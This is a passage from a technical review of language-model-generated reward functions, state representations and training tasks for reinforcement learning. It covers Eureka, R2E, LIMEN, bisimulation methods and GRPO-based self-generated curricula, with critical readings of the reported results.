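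LEARN-Opt did not use the human-written metrics, and the best of its ten runs did about as well as Eureka. But Cardenoso and Caarls used those metrics to find that run. Someone without a metric would not know which run to keep, and the average run was poor. Cardenoso and Caarls also used the metrics to choose how many scoring programs LEARN-Opt should have, by checking which settings most often gave the same winner as the metrics. People also wrote the descriptions of the robots, partly from the simulator's source code.

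Giving LEARN-Opt the human-written metrics during the search helped considerably on some tasks but didn't make the search reliable on all of them. The ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, almost matching its speed with the original reward, and the quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. Results improved only slightly for the humanoid and the cabinet, and got worse for Cartpole.

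### Are they as good as human rewards?

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, another system from October. They note that Eureka revises only the best reward function from the previous round, so one bad round can lose a good design. R2E keeps the five best functions found so far and gives the language model three roles: inventing new reward terms, making the best function more stable, and combining two good functions.

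Chang and colleagues compared R2E with Eureka and the simulator's human-written rewards on six robot tasks, using the same language model for both systems. A score of 0 in this table matches training on a reward for success alone, and a score of 1 matches the human-written reward:

| Task | Eureka | R2E |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| ANYmal | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Quadcopter | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| Allegro hand | 1.70 | 2.07 |
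| Cabinet | 3.10 | 8.13 |
| Shadow hand | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| Average | 1.46 | 2.49 |

R2E matched or beat the human reward on every task, but one task inflates its average advantage. On the cabinet-opening task, the human reward scored only 0.12 on the task's own metric, compared with 1.00 for R2E. Without that task, the averages are 1.13 for Eureka and 1.36 for R2E.

The comparison is also uneven because R2E tries eighty reward functions and selects the one that scores best on the same metric later used to evaluate it. The human baseline is a single function that came with the simulator, and nobody searched for a better one. After one round of sixteen candidates, R2E's ant scored 4.83, below the 6.33 from the human reward. It took five rounds to reach 7.26.

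Judging by these experiments, a large search with a capable model usually finds a reward function at least as good as the benchmark's own, provided that someone has written a suitable metric. A single attempt is much less dependable. In the grid worlds, a human-written reward beat the model's one-shot reward on DoorKey and LavaGap, but did far worse than the model's refined reward on KeyCorridor. None of the experiments gave human experts as many training runs as the language model, so they can't show which designs better rewards.

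### Do the policies cope with changed conditions?

There is much less evidence that generated rewards produce robust policies. R2E, the Reward Design Agent and LEARN-Opt select rewards by how well the resulting policies perform in the simulated task used for training. LEARN-Opt's final tests included mild variation, starting each policy from 128 random initial conditions.

Some of LEARN-Opt's reward functions worked less well with new training seeds. The ant's average speed was 6.27 with the seed used in the search but 5.30 with the four new ones. This is a concern for an engineer who plans to retrain the robot later, but it doesn't mean that the original policies were fragile, since a policy can work well even if its reward function can't reliably produce another one like it.

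ROOT's trotting policy transferred to a real Unitree Go2. In seven or eight trials per controller, it had a more regular rhythm and steadier coordination between diagonal legs than either the manufacturer's controller or one trained on a human-written reward. This is encouraging, because moving from simulation to a real robot changes the physics. But the measurements cover gait quality, and the simulated gait tests used a fixed speed with random pushes switched off, so the results don't show how the robot would handle a heavy load or a slippery floor.

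DrEureka addresses the problem more directly by generating physics randomisation along with the reward. If its policies are robust, much of that robustness may come from the randomisation. Separating the two effects would require testing generated and human-written rewards under the same randomisation.

A search over reward functions could also select for robustness if the designer added heavier bodies, slippery floors and pushes to the test set. This would need no extra training runs, because the search already trains a policy for every candidate reward function. The designer would still have to decide which changes to include and what counts as success under them.

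## Learned and generated state representations

Even with a sound reward, a policy can rely on the wrong features, like the mouse that ran to the corner instead of finding the cheese. Suppose a delivery robot trains in a building where a red mat lies in front of every lift. The mat may be easier to pick out in a camera image than the lift, but a robot that heads for the mat will stop in the wrong place if someone moves it. The mat is a spurious feature because it predicts reward during training without causing it.

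How an environment describes a situation affects which features the policy relies on. For example, encoding the dish's position six times made the mouse more likely to pursue the dish instead of the cheese. Irrelevant features can do harm even when they don't predict reward. A moving background takes up part of the network's capacity, and a new background produces inputs unlike any from training.

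### Learned features and observation mappings

An encoder is a neural network inside the agent that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called a code. It trains along with the policy. Unlike a change to the observation mapping, it does not alter the observations the environment sends.

An encoder can discard or combine information, but it can't recover anything missing from the observation. An observation mapping can add information, such as the terrain heights that ANYmal receives, because it can draw on the simulator's full state.

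### Grouping situations by what follows

Bisimulation is a rule for deciding which differences an encoder may ignore. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar states. This rule is too strict for continuous problems, where a tiny difference in reward would separate two states. Researchers therefore use a distance, which for a given policy is:

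d(i, j) = |rᵢ − rⱼ| + γ W(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the expected reward in state i, and Pᵢ is the distribution over next states from i. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. W uses d as the distance between states, so the definition of d is recursive.

In an invented example, a robot walks along a corridor past a window. The sky outside is randomly clear or cloudy at each step. The robot moves from the far position to the near one, then to the goal, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. All other rewards are zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

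| Pair of states | Difference in reward | Distance between next states | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near with clouds, near with clear sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Far with clouds, far with clear sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near, finished | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Far, finished | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Far, near | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |

The sky never affects the distance between states, because it changes neither the reward nor the robot's next position. The far and finished states give the same immediate reward, but they are 0.9 apart because only the far state leads to a reward later.

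### Deep bisimulation for control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder whose output codes match this distance. Their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), samples pairs of stored experiences, and a second network predicts the code that follows each one. DBC trains the encoder to make the distance between the two current codes equal the difference in reward plus γ times the distance between the two predictions. The policy trains at the same time and receives only the code.

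They tested DBC on simulated bodies that an agent controls from camera images. The background was plain, filled with drifting coloured circles, or replaced by natural video. On plain backgrounds, a method that learns by reconstructing the image generally did best. With circles, DBC performed about as well as before, while the other methods began to do worse. With natural video, DBC did substantially better than the others. They also trained agents with circles and tested them on video, and concluded that the encoder ignored the background whatever it contained.

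In a highway simulator with clouds, shadows and changing light, a car trained with DBC drove 179 metres on average. A car trained with the same learning algorithm but no special objective for the encoder drove 123 metres. This comparison measures how well agents learn among distractions, which is easier than coping with new ones.

In theory, an exact bisimulation code keeps only the causes of current and future reward, so it would leave out the red mat. But if mats and lifts always appear together in training, an encoder could track either one and fit the data equally well. Like a regret-based curriculum, bisimulation needs some distinguishing levels, where mats and lifts appear separately.

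### When every distance is zero

Suppose the robot in the corridor hasn't learned to walk and never reaches the goal. Every reward in its data is zero, so setting all the distances to zero satisfies the formula. The encoder can then give every observation the same code. If it does, the policy gets no information about where the robot is, which makes it harder for the robot to find the reward that would separate the codes again.

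Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) analysed this collapse in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* and proved that, when transitions are deterministic, the average distance between states equals the average difference in reward divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 in half of the states the policy visits, the average distance is 5. If only 1% of those states have the reward, the average falls to about 0.2. The original definition of the distance doesn't have this flaw because it compares states under every possible action, including those the policy never takes. DBC uses only the policy's own actions because comparing all of them is impractical with images.

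The recursion can also make the distances between codes grow without limit if the network that predicts the next code keeps placing its predictions further apart.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong propose three repairs:

- **A size limit.** They cap the length of every code at the largest value the range of rewards can justify, which prevents explosion.
- **A curiosity bonus.** The agent earns extra reward where its prediction of the next code is wrong. This encourages exploration and makes rewards differ between states even before it finds the real one.
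- **Inverse dynamics.** A further network has to work out the agent's action from the codes before and after it. The code must then retain what the agent controls, while a background that the agent can't influence is of no use for this.

They tested these repairs on a cart that has to balance a pole, with the range of angles that earn a reward cut to 1% of its usual size. DBC struggled, but ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded. When they added irrelevant random numbers to the input, ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, while DBC with both the size limit and the curiosity bonus still solved the task. On a car that must rock its way up a hill, every method without the bonus earned almost nothing. DBC with only the bonus was unstable, so it needed the size limit as well.

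*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) bases the representation on what the agent can control instead of on reward. This avoids the need for an informative reward, but a representation based only on control can leave out information the agent needs. For example, a robot arm can't move the target it has to reach, but the representation must still include the target's position.

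### Do learned representations still help?

The largest later comparison, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), tested seven methods, five of which learn such distances, on 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC consistently performed worst. Grey video backgrounds, which much of the earlier work had used, were hardly more difficult than plain ones for the two methods that don't learn distances.

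The differences between methods often came from other parts of their design. SAC is the ordinary learning algorithm that all of them build on. DeepMDP trains the encoder to predict the reward and its own next code, without computing distances between states. These are average returns over six tasks with physical measurements as input, out of a maximum of 1,000:

| Method | Learns a distance | As published | With layer normalisation |
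|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with a size limit | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in each code to a standard range. Adding it to DeepMDP more than doubled the method's score, bringing it level with SimSR, the best of the distance methods on these tasks. SimSR already normalises its codes and also predicts the next one, and Luo and colleagues attribute most of its success to these two features. The size limit more than doubled DBC's score, which supports using the limit as a repair.

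Luo and colleagues also measured how well the encoders filter out noise. If p is the average distance between codes for the same physical state under different noise, and n is the average distance between codes for randomly chosen states, the score is (n − p)/(n + p). A perfect filter scores 1. Encoders trained only to match the distance scored lower than encoders trained only to predict their own next code, so the distance itself seems to contribute little. The kind of noise was the same in training and testing, so these scores don't measure robustness to new distractions.

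*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests its method, VIBES, on new backgrounds. VIBES keeps the idea of bisimulation but doesn't compute a distance between states. It modifies Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains the policy inside that model. Dreamer compresses its observations into a code that must contain enough detail to redraw the camera image, including the background. In VIBES, the code only has to predict the reward and the next code. A second network predicts the next code from the full history of observations, and the encoder is penalised when this network predicts better than the current code does, since that means the code has lost something useful. VIBES also adds noise to the code, which limits how much information it can carry. This limit pushes the encoder to discard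 the background, which neither prediction requirement forces it to do.

The tests combined background videos the agents had never seen with changing body colours and a moving camera. Average returns over six tasks were:

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the second network | 606 |
| HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation method | 599 |
| VIBES trained to redraw the image | 417 |
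| DreamerV3 | 277 |
| DBC | 68 |

This is good evidence that a representation based on reward and prediction can help with unfamiliar backgrounds. The most informative comparison is with the row for redrawing the image, because that version uses the same network design with a different objective. On a walking task, however, the version that redraws the image scored higher than VIBES, 639 to 574.

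Results were different for a robot arm working in front of photographs of real rooms, which stayed still during each episode. For each camera image of the arm lifting a cube, Freed and colleagues found the images with the most similar codes. With DreamerV3, 41% of these showed the same room, compared with 8% for VIBES. Yet VIBES did not earn significantly higher returns than DreamerV3 on either of two tasks. It used less than a third as many learned parameters, so ignoring the background may mainly save capacity when the background is still and the network is large.

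VIBES also depends on an informative reward. If every reward is zero, a constant code predicts both the reward and the next code perfectly. The encoder also discards whatever the current reward doesn't depend on, so according to Freed and colleagues, it has to learn again when the reward changes. Zhang and colleagues did reuse an encoder trained for walking on standing and running tasks, which depend on much the same features. They would not expect it to work for picking up objects, since an encoder trained for walking doesn't need to represent objects.

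### Features written as code

*LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LESR, which changes the agent's input instead of training an encoder with a special objective. A language model writes code that computes extra features from the existing ones. For example, in a maze where the agent receives its own coordinates and the target's, the code might add the distance between them. The search follows a loop like Eureka's, in which a language model writes several candidate programs, a separate policy trains briefly with each, and the results guide the next round. The prompt explains what each number in the observation means. Each program contains one function that computes new features and another that uses them to compute an intrinsic reward, a bonus added to the task's own reward. The policy receives the original observation and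 the new features. As feedback, the language model gets each policy's return and a measure of how smoothly the reward varies with each feature.

After the last round, a new policy trains for longer with the best candidate. Neither this training nor the resulting policy uses the language model.

The Lipschitz constant measures smoothness as the largest change in reward per unit of change in a feature. Suppose a gripper earns a reward of 1 − 2x when it is x metres from an object. At one moment the gripper's position is 0.50 metres and the object is 0.05 metres away, so the reward is 0.9. At another, the gripper's position is 0.51 metres and the object is 0.45 metres away, so the reward is 0.1. The change in reward per metre is 0.8/0.01 = 80 for the gripper's position, but only 0.8/0.4 = 2 for the distance to the object. A network can learn to predict reward more easily from the distance because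 similar distances have similar rewards.

Wang, Qu and colleagues prove that, with deterministic transitions and policies, a smoother reward lowers an upper bound on the value function's Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply the function varies. Bisimulation has a similar property, since two states can't differ in value by more than the bisimulation distance between them. But the Lipschitz constant depends on units. Expressing a distance in millimetres instead of metres divides the constant by 1,000 without adding any information, so a low constant doesn't by itself identify a useful feature.

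### What LESR improved

On five simulated locomotion tasks, LESR raised returns by an average of 29% over TD3, the learning algorithm it used. A swimming robot accounts for much of this with a gain of 93%, and the average for the other four is 13%. The robotics tasks show better what each part contributed. These are success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | TD3 | Eureka | Features only | Intrinsic reward only | Full LESR |
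|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 7 | 7 | 78 | 6 | 91 |
| Open a door | 53 | 83 | 46 | 63 | 88 |
| Use a hammer | 28 | 32 | 22 | 29 | 53 |
| Ant, open maze | 0 | 13 | 0 | 15 | 17 |
| Ant, medium maze | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Ant, large maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

For pushing, nearly all the improvement came from the new features, and neither Eureka's reward nor LESR's own intrinsic reward helped without them. In the mazes, the intrinsic reward produced most of the gain and the features alone produced none. The hammer results varied so much between runs that the difference there is uncertain.

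Feedback also improved the results. When the language model wrote ten candidates in a single round, the average gain on the robotics tasks was 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for the full search. The chosen features were fairly consistent across searches. All four separate searches for the swimming robot included the sines or cosines of the joint angles, the relative angles between neighbouring links, and kinetic energy.

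To test transfer, the team used the finished functions with two other learning algorithms, without a new search. Average success on the robotics tasks rose by 34 points with PPO and 20 with SAC. PPO's success at opening the door went from 0.1% to 94.8%. The functions can therefore help more than one algorithm, but because the tasks stayed the same, these results don't show that the policies would cope with a heavier object or a faulty sensor. A formula can even introduce a new weakness. For instance, if the code for kinetic energy uses a fixed mass, its result will be wrong once the robot picks up a load.

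LESR also needs observations made of named, physically meaningful variables. A language model can write a formula for the distance between a gripper and a cube if it knows which numbers give their positions, but it can't write one from the brightness of individual pixels. Because LESR computes its features from the existing observation, it can't add information that the observation lacks.

*DeLF* (Afshar and Li, 2024) started earlier in the design process, with only a description of the task in ordinary language. A language model proposed the whole observation and action space and then wrote the environment's code, whereas the LIMEN system searches for observations and rewards together. For a program that recommends products, the model correctly included the customer's purchase history, which the agent needs to learn the customer's preferences. Afshar and Li measured how much description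 the user had to write and how many corrections the code needed before it ran. Getting the code to run took between two and about ten attempts in four environments, with a person checking the design and reporting errors. Code that runs may still omit something the agent needs, and detecting the omission requires training a policy.

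## Designing rewards and observations together

Eureka writes a reward function for an environment whose observations an engineer has already chosen. LESR adds features to existing observations and a bonus to an existing reward. Neither shows whether a language model can design several parts of an environment at once when none of them works yet.

### Removing one design choice at a time

Park and colleagues measured how much benchmark tasks depend on the design choices built into them. They used three simulated robots: a humanoid that has to run, a robot hand (AllegroHand) that turns an object to a target orientation, and ANYmal, which follows speed commands. In each experiment, they replaced one human choice with a raw version that needs little or no engineering. Raw observations are the simulator's entire state, raw actions are motor torques, and the raw reward is the task's true objective.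 They then scored every policy in a fully raw environment. The scores are in different units for each robot:

| Change to the training environment | Humanoid | AllegroHand | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,554 | 38,777 | −45 |
| Raw reward | 5,237 | 0 | −2,789 |
| Raw actions | 67 | 21,530 | −2,499 |
| Raw observations | 0 | 2,114 | −2,656 |
| No early end to episodes | 705 | 0 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 5,735 | 0 | −17 |
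| Single goal | – | 141,155 | −2,516 |

Raw observations cut the humanoid's score from 7,554 to 0, even though they contain the full state. The problem is the form of the information. Suppose a robot walks forward at 1 metre per second. In map coordinates, its velocity is (1, 0) when it faces east and (0, 1) when it faces north, so the policy has to learn that both mean walking forward. Engineers rotate the velocity into the robot's own frame, where it is (1, 0) in both cases. They also rescale the numbers and leave out irrelevant ones.

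Training with a single goal instead of varied goals more than tripled the AllegroHand's score, probably because the policy practised only the one goal used in the raw test environment. This policy would probably do worse with other target orientations, so the higher score doesn't mean the hand is more capable. ANYmal's score fell sharply with a single goal, so variety seems to have helped it learn.

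How much each choice mattered depended on the robot. Ending episodes early was essential for the humanoid and the hand but made no difference to ANYmal. An engineer with a new robot can't tell from these results which choices will matter.

### Why improving one part at a time gets stuck

Park and colleagues next asked what would happen if the parts were improved one at a time. They assumed that a perfect assistant could supply the human design for any part on request, so the search only had to accept or reject each one. It chose the better observations, then the better actions, then the better reward, and repeated the cycle until no single change helped.

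In all three environments, this search could get stuck in a local optimum, a design that isn't the best but that no single change improves. These optima differed from one another in at least two types of design choice and sometimes four.

An invented example shows how this happens. A robot has to pick up a cup, and the designer can change the observations, the reward or both:

| | Reward for success only | Bonus for approaching the cup |
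|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | 10% | 6% |
| Observations with the cup's relative position | 8% | 80% |

The bonus mostly adds noise when the robot has raw observations, because the robot can't easily tell which way the cup is. With better observations but no bonus, it rarely receives any reward to learn from. A search that starts in the top left cell and tests one change at a time therefore rejects both changes and stops at 10%.

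Design choices can also substitute for each other. *LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues) uses a language model to split long manipulation tasks into subtasks with easier variants, so the robot can learn from rewards for success alone.

Park and colleagues varied six types of choice. With a raw and a human version of each, there are at most 64 combinations, so an engineer could try them all. When a language model writes new code for each part, the number of versions is practically unlimited, and trying them all is no longer possible.

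### Eureka with more than one part to design

Eureka's loop can generate any part of an environment that is written as code. Park and colleagues used it with GPT-4 on ANYmal, running five rounds of 16 candidates. They scored each policy by exp(−d), where d is the distance from the commanded motion. A perfect policy scores 1, and the human design scored 0.973.

| Parts that Eureka designed | Score |
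|---|---|
| Reward | 0.986 |
| Observations | 0.967 |
| Actions | 0.982 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward, observations and actions | No working code |

Eureka matched the human design when it wrote one part and people had designed the rest. Its score fell to 0.196 when it had to write the reward and the observations together.

Much of the drop may occur because a joint search needs a good reward function and a good observation mapping in the same candidate. Suppose one in ten of each is good enough. A search for either one alone would produce, on average, eight good candidates out of 80, but in a joint search only about one candidate in a hundred would have both. The feedback is also less useful, because it's unclear from a low score which part is at fault.

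These results come from one robot and the 2024 version of GPT-4. Language models have since become much better at writing code, so the failure to produce a working program for all three parts is particularly dated. The local optima are a more lasting obstacle, since they appeared even when the search had access to good human designs.

### How LIMEN searches for both

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, returned to the problem with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their system, LIMEN, dates from May 2026 and changes the observation mapping and the reward function together:

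1. The language model receives a description of the task and a list of the variables in the simulator's state. It writes two Python programs. One turns the state into an observation of up to 512 numbers, and the other computes the reward at each step.
2. LIMEN checks that both programs run and produce outputs of the right shape. On grid-world tasks, a short training run also removes designs with almost no success.
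3. PPO trains policies from scratch with the two programs, using three random seeds. A success metric written by people scores the policies, and the average is the design's fitness.
4. The design goes into an archive, which is a grid with the size of the observation along one axis and the complexity of the reward code along the other. Each cell keeps its best design.
5. LIMEN picks a parent from the archive, usually favouring designs with high fitness. The language model sees the parent's code and success rate, other good designs, some very different ones, and error messages from recent failures. It writes a modified design, which goes back to step 2.

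The search ends after 30 rounds and returns the design with the highest fitness. Searches for all five tasks in the experiments took about 11 hours on one graphics processor and cost $17.50 in language-model fees.

The archive is meant to keep the search from settling on one idea too early. A design with ten observations and a short reward function doesn't have to compete with one that has 200 observations and a long reward function, so both can be kept and used to generate new designs. With only 30 candidates, however, the designs typically spread over 15 to 20 cells, and in many cells no designs ever competed. Jaswal and colleagues didn't test LIMEN without the archive, so its contribution is unknown.

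They believe LIMEN is the first system to search jointly for observation and reward programs starting from raw simulator state. The claim depends on how narrowly one defines the problem. Park and colleagues had already tried such a search with Eureka, though it worked badly. *LERO* (2025) also evolves reward functions and observation code together, for teams of agents that each see only part of the situation. Its language model combines pieces of successful candidates and introduces variations. (The "reward observation space" that Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, search is something else, namely the variables that the reward function reads.)

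### Results on five tasks

Three of LIMEN's tasks take place in grid worlds. The other two use a simulated robot arm (Panda) and the four-legged Go1. After each search, Jaswal and colleagues trained new policies on the winning design with ten random seeds:

| Task | Requirement for success | During the search, 3 seeds | Retrained, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy grid | Pick up a blue pyramid | 99% | 99% |
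| Medium grid | Put a yellow pyramid next to a green square | 97% | 99% |
| Hard grid | Pick up a pyramid, which turns into a ball, and put the ball next to a hexagon in a four-room grid | 76% | 85% |
| Panda | Follow a moving target with an average error below 2 cm | 67% | 45% |
| Go1 | Stay up despite pushes, on average within 10 cm of the start | 55% | 48% |

The ten-seed results are more reliable than the search's own scores, because a search that keeps the best of 30 designs, each tested with only three seeds, tends to pick one that had lucky seeds. Success on Panda fell by 22 points on retraining, even though the new policies trained for just as long. On the grid tasks, the new policies trained for longer, which may explain the improvement on the hard grid task.

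Jaswal and colleagues also ran LIMEN on one part at a time. The reward-only search, which kept the default observations, reached only 19% on the medium grid and 1% on the hard one. The observation-only search, which kept a reward for success alone, reached 0% on Panda. The main argument for the joint search is that it never fell below 45%.

But on Panda, the joint search reached only 45%, while the reward-only search reached 70%. Jaswal and colleagues blame the complexity of the joint search's observations, and suggest penalising large ones. The policy network for Panda was small, with 32 units in each layer, so 94 observations may have been more than it could use well. In principle, the joint search could have kept the default observations and found the same reward, so the shortfall is a failure of the search, which had a larger space of designs to explore with the same 30 candidates.

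An engineer could instead run both single-part searches and keep the better result, using roughly twice the compute. This would give 100% on the easy grid, 99% on the medium one, 70% on Panda and 44% on Go1. The joint search beats this by four percentage points on Go1 and by a wide margin only on the hard grid, where the observation-only search reached at most 33%.

### How reliable the search is

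Retraining one design with ten seeds tests only whether that design works reliably, so Jaswal and colleagues also repeated the joint search five times on each grid task to see whether a new search would find an equally good one. All five searches reached final success rates of 97 to 100% on the easy grid and 87 to 100% on the medium grid. On the hard grid, two searches reached 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%.

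The 85% in the main results comes from the best of these five searches. The five averaged below 35%, about the same as the upper limit for the observation-only search. Nobody repeated the single-part searches, so it is unclear whether a typical joint search would beat them on the one task where the joint search seemed clearly better. An engineer with a hard task should expect to run the search several times, which is affordable at these prices.

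The evidence that LIMEN's feedback helps is stronger. Jaswal and colleagues asked the same language model for 30 designs for each of four tasks, without showing it any earlier results. The designs' average success rate was 2.1% on the medium grid, 0.8% on the hard one, 10.9% on Panda and 21.5% on Go1. Even the best of the 30 designs did far worse than LIMEN's best on every task. On the hard grid, though, this compares 30 designs with the luckiest of five searches.

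### What the evolved programs contain

The observation programs often compute the kinds of features human engineers would choose, such as relative positions, distances and the current stage of the task. For the medium grid, one feature was the nearest free tile next to the green square, which is where the agent should put the pyramid.

Jaswal and colleagues conclude that poor observations limit learning on the grid tasks, because the default ones don't describe how objects relate to each other. But the default observation also covers only a 7 by 7 patch around the agent, while the evolved programs scan the whole grid for the pyramid and report its position. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information that the agents in the reward-only search never received. Restricting the evolved programs to the same patch would separate the two explanations.

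During the search, an early version of the Go1 reward gave the robot credit for staying near its starting point only while it was upright, so a tilting robot had no incentive to return. A later version dropped this condition, and success rose from 32% to 55%. The later design also had new observations, so the reward change may not account for the whole increase.

At least one of the winning rewards appears faulty. In the published code for the easy grid, the agent earns 10 for picking up the pyramid and 1 for each step spent facing it. An agent that faced the pyramid for 70 of the 80 steps would earn 70, or about 50 after discounting. The best policy for this reward is therefore to keep facing the pyramid and never pick it up. Jaswal and colleagues state that the reward preserves the correct optimal policy, but this is not true of the reward in the published code.

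The trained agents nevertheless picked up the pyramid in 99% of episodes. LIMEN selects a design by what PPO learns from it in a limited time, so it misses any fault that PPO doesn't exploit in that time. If longer training led the agents to stare, the success metric would expose the fault. Until someone tests this, the design can be considered safe only with roughly the same algorithm and amount of training.

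### Retraining under harder conditions

Jaswal and colleagues also tested the two robot designs under changed conditions, with five seeds each:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Go1, original pushes | 50.3% |
| Go1, twice the push force | 17.8% |
| Go1, more frequent pushes | 10.3% |
| Panda, original path | 53.9% |
| Panda, target 1.5 times as fast | 45.1% |
| Panda, larger path | 29.9% |

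Each condition used newly trained policies, so this experiment tests whether the observation and reward programs remain useful when the physics changes. It doesn't measure the robustness of a finished policy. A Go1 policy trained only with the original pushes might do much worse than 17.8% against pushes twice as strong, but there is no result for that case.

It is also hard to judge from these numbers how good the designs are, because doubling the push force makes the task harder for any robot, and some of the pushes may be impossible to withstand. Training policies with a human design under the same conditions would have provided a comparison. Jaswal and colleagues conclude only that the designs retain some useful structure, since success didn't fall to zero.

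The code may explain why the larger path harmed Panda more than the faster target did. Panda's observations include predictions of the target's position up to 1.6 seconds ahead. The observation program can read the frequencies and phases of the target's motion from the simulator, but the listed variables don't include the size of the path. If the program uses the original size, its predictions remain correct for a faster target but are wrong on a larger path. Retraining can only partly compensate, because the observation program stays the same.

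### Information a real robot may lack

The variables that make these predictions possible are privileged, meaning that they are available in the simulator but may not be available to a real robot. A Panda arm that follows a person's hand has no access to the equation of the hand's movement. Go1's observations include the exact force of each push and the robot's exact distance from its starting point. A real Go1 would have to estimate both from its sensors, just as Solo12 needed a second network to estimate its own speed.

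The reward program can safely use privileged information, such as the simulator's state, because the robot needs rewards only during training. The observation program has to keep running after deployment, so it can use only what the robot can sense or estimate. If a search for observations can read the simulator's state, it may find a design that works only in simulation.

Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The simplest remedy is to give the observation program only the variables that the robot's sensors provide, and let the reward program read everything. Another is to train a second policy, which receives realistic observations, to imitate the first, as Li, Li and Hutter did to cope with errors in ANYmal's terrain map. LIMEN's experiments include neither remedy, so it is unknown how much of its success would remain with either one.

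The state that LIMEN starts from isn't entirely raw either. For Go1, it already includes the direction of gravity and the velocity in the robot's own frame. Park and colleagues count this kind of conversion as human design. For Panda, it includes the distance from the gripper to the target, which the main term of the evolved reward depends on. People also chose the actions, the states in which episodes begin and the rules for ending them. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, any of these choices could ruin training.

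LIMEN also needs someone to write the success metric. Cardenoso and Caarls had language models write metrics for their reward search, but an unreliable metric would be a greater risk in a joint search, because a low score could be due to the reward, the observations or the metric itself.

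## Generated training tasks for language-model agents

In LIMEN, Eureka and DiCode, a language model designs an environment for a separate, much smaller policy network. A language model can also be the agent being trained. Its environment is then a collection of tasks, such as changing a flight booking with an airline's software tools, and researchers increasingly use language models to write these tasks too.

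### Learning from a checker

The agent's observation is the text so far, including the task and the output of any tools it has used. Its action is the text it writes next, which may include a tool call. At the end of the attempt, a program called a checker inspects the result and gives a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a programming task, the checker might run the agent's code on test inputs.

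When the agent is a language model, PPO's value function is a second large network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without one, as Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, explain in their survey. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

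μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. When two of eight attempts succeed, Aᵢ is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure.

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every Aᵢ is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. The same happens when all eight succeed. The model's success rate on a task determines how often this occurs:

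| Success rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 0% |
| 20% | 17% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 0% | 17% |
| 95% | 0% | 66% |

A fixed set of tasks may therefore teach the model less as it improves, which is the main reason to generate tasks during training.

### A model that resets its own puzzle generator

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, had Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, redesign its own training tasks. Each task is a puzzle on a square grid with holes. Several pieces, called agents, have to reach their goals without colliding or landing in a hole, and sometimes one has to wait for another to pass. A single language model plans all the routes and writes them in one answer.

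The puzzle generator has three settings for each grid size from 3 by 3 to 10 by 10. They control the size's share of the training puzzles, how many squares are holes, and how many puzzles require a wait. The training loop adjusts these 24 numbers:

1. The generator makes 4,000 puzzles. Its settings in the first round are random.
2. GRPO trains the model on the puzzles, with eight attempts at each.
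3. The model tries a fixed set of validation puzzles. A program counts each type of failure at each grid size, such as collisions and missed goals.
4. The model receives these counts, a record of earlier settings and results, and some written guidelines. It proposes new settings for the next round.

The loop ran for three rounds. All the training and validation puzzles had two pieces, while the test puzzles had three, four or five, so the test measured success on held-out levels. These are the percentages of valid answers:

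| Pieces | Before training | Random settings throughout | Settings chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 26.7 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 15.1 | 18.7 |

Practice on puzzles with two pieces clearly helps on puzzles with more pieces, since even random settings produced most of the improvement. The settings the model chose raised the success rate further, by about a quarter on each test. With five pieces, however, the gain of 3.6 points is only about two standard errors on 900 puzzles, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs.

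The baseline is also weak. It used one random configuration throughout training, and the comparison doesn't include fresh random settings each round or a simple hand-written schedule. On walking robots, similar baselines achieved much of the benefit of elaborate curricula. Chen and colleagues also claim that their model beats larger commercial models at designing environments, but the results compare those models only at solving puzzles.

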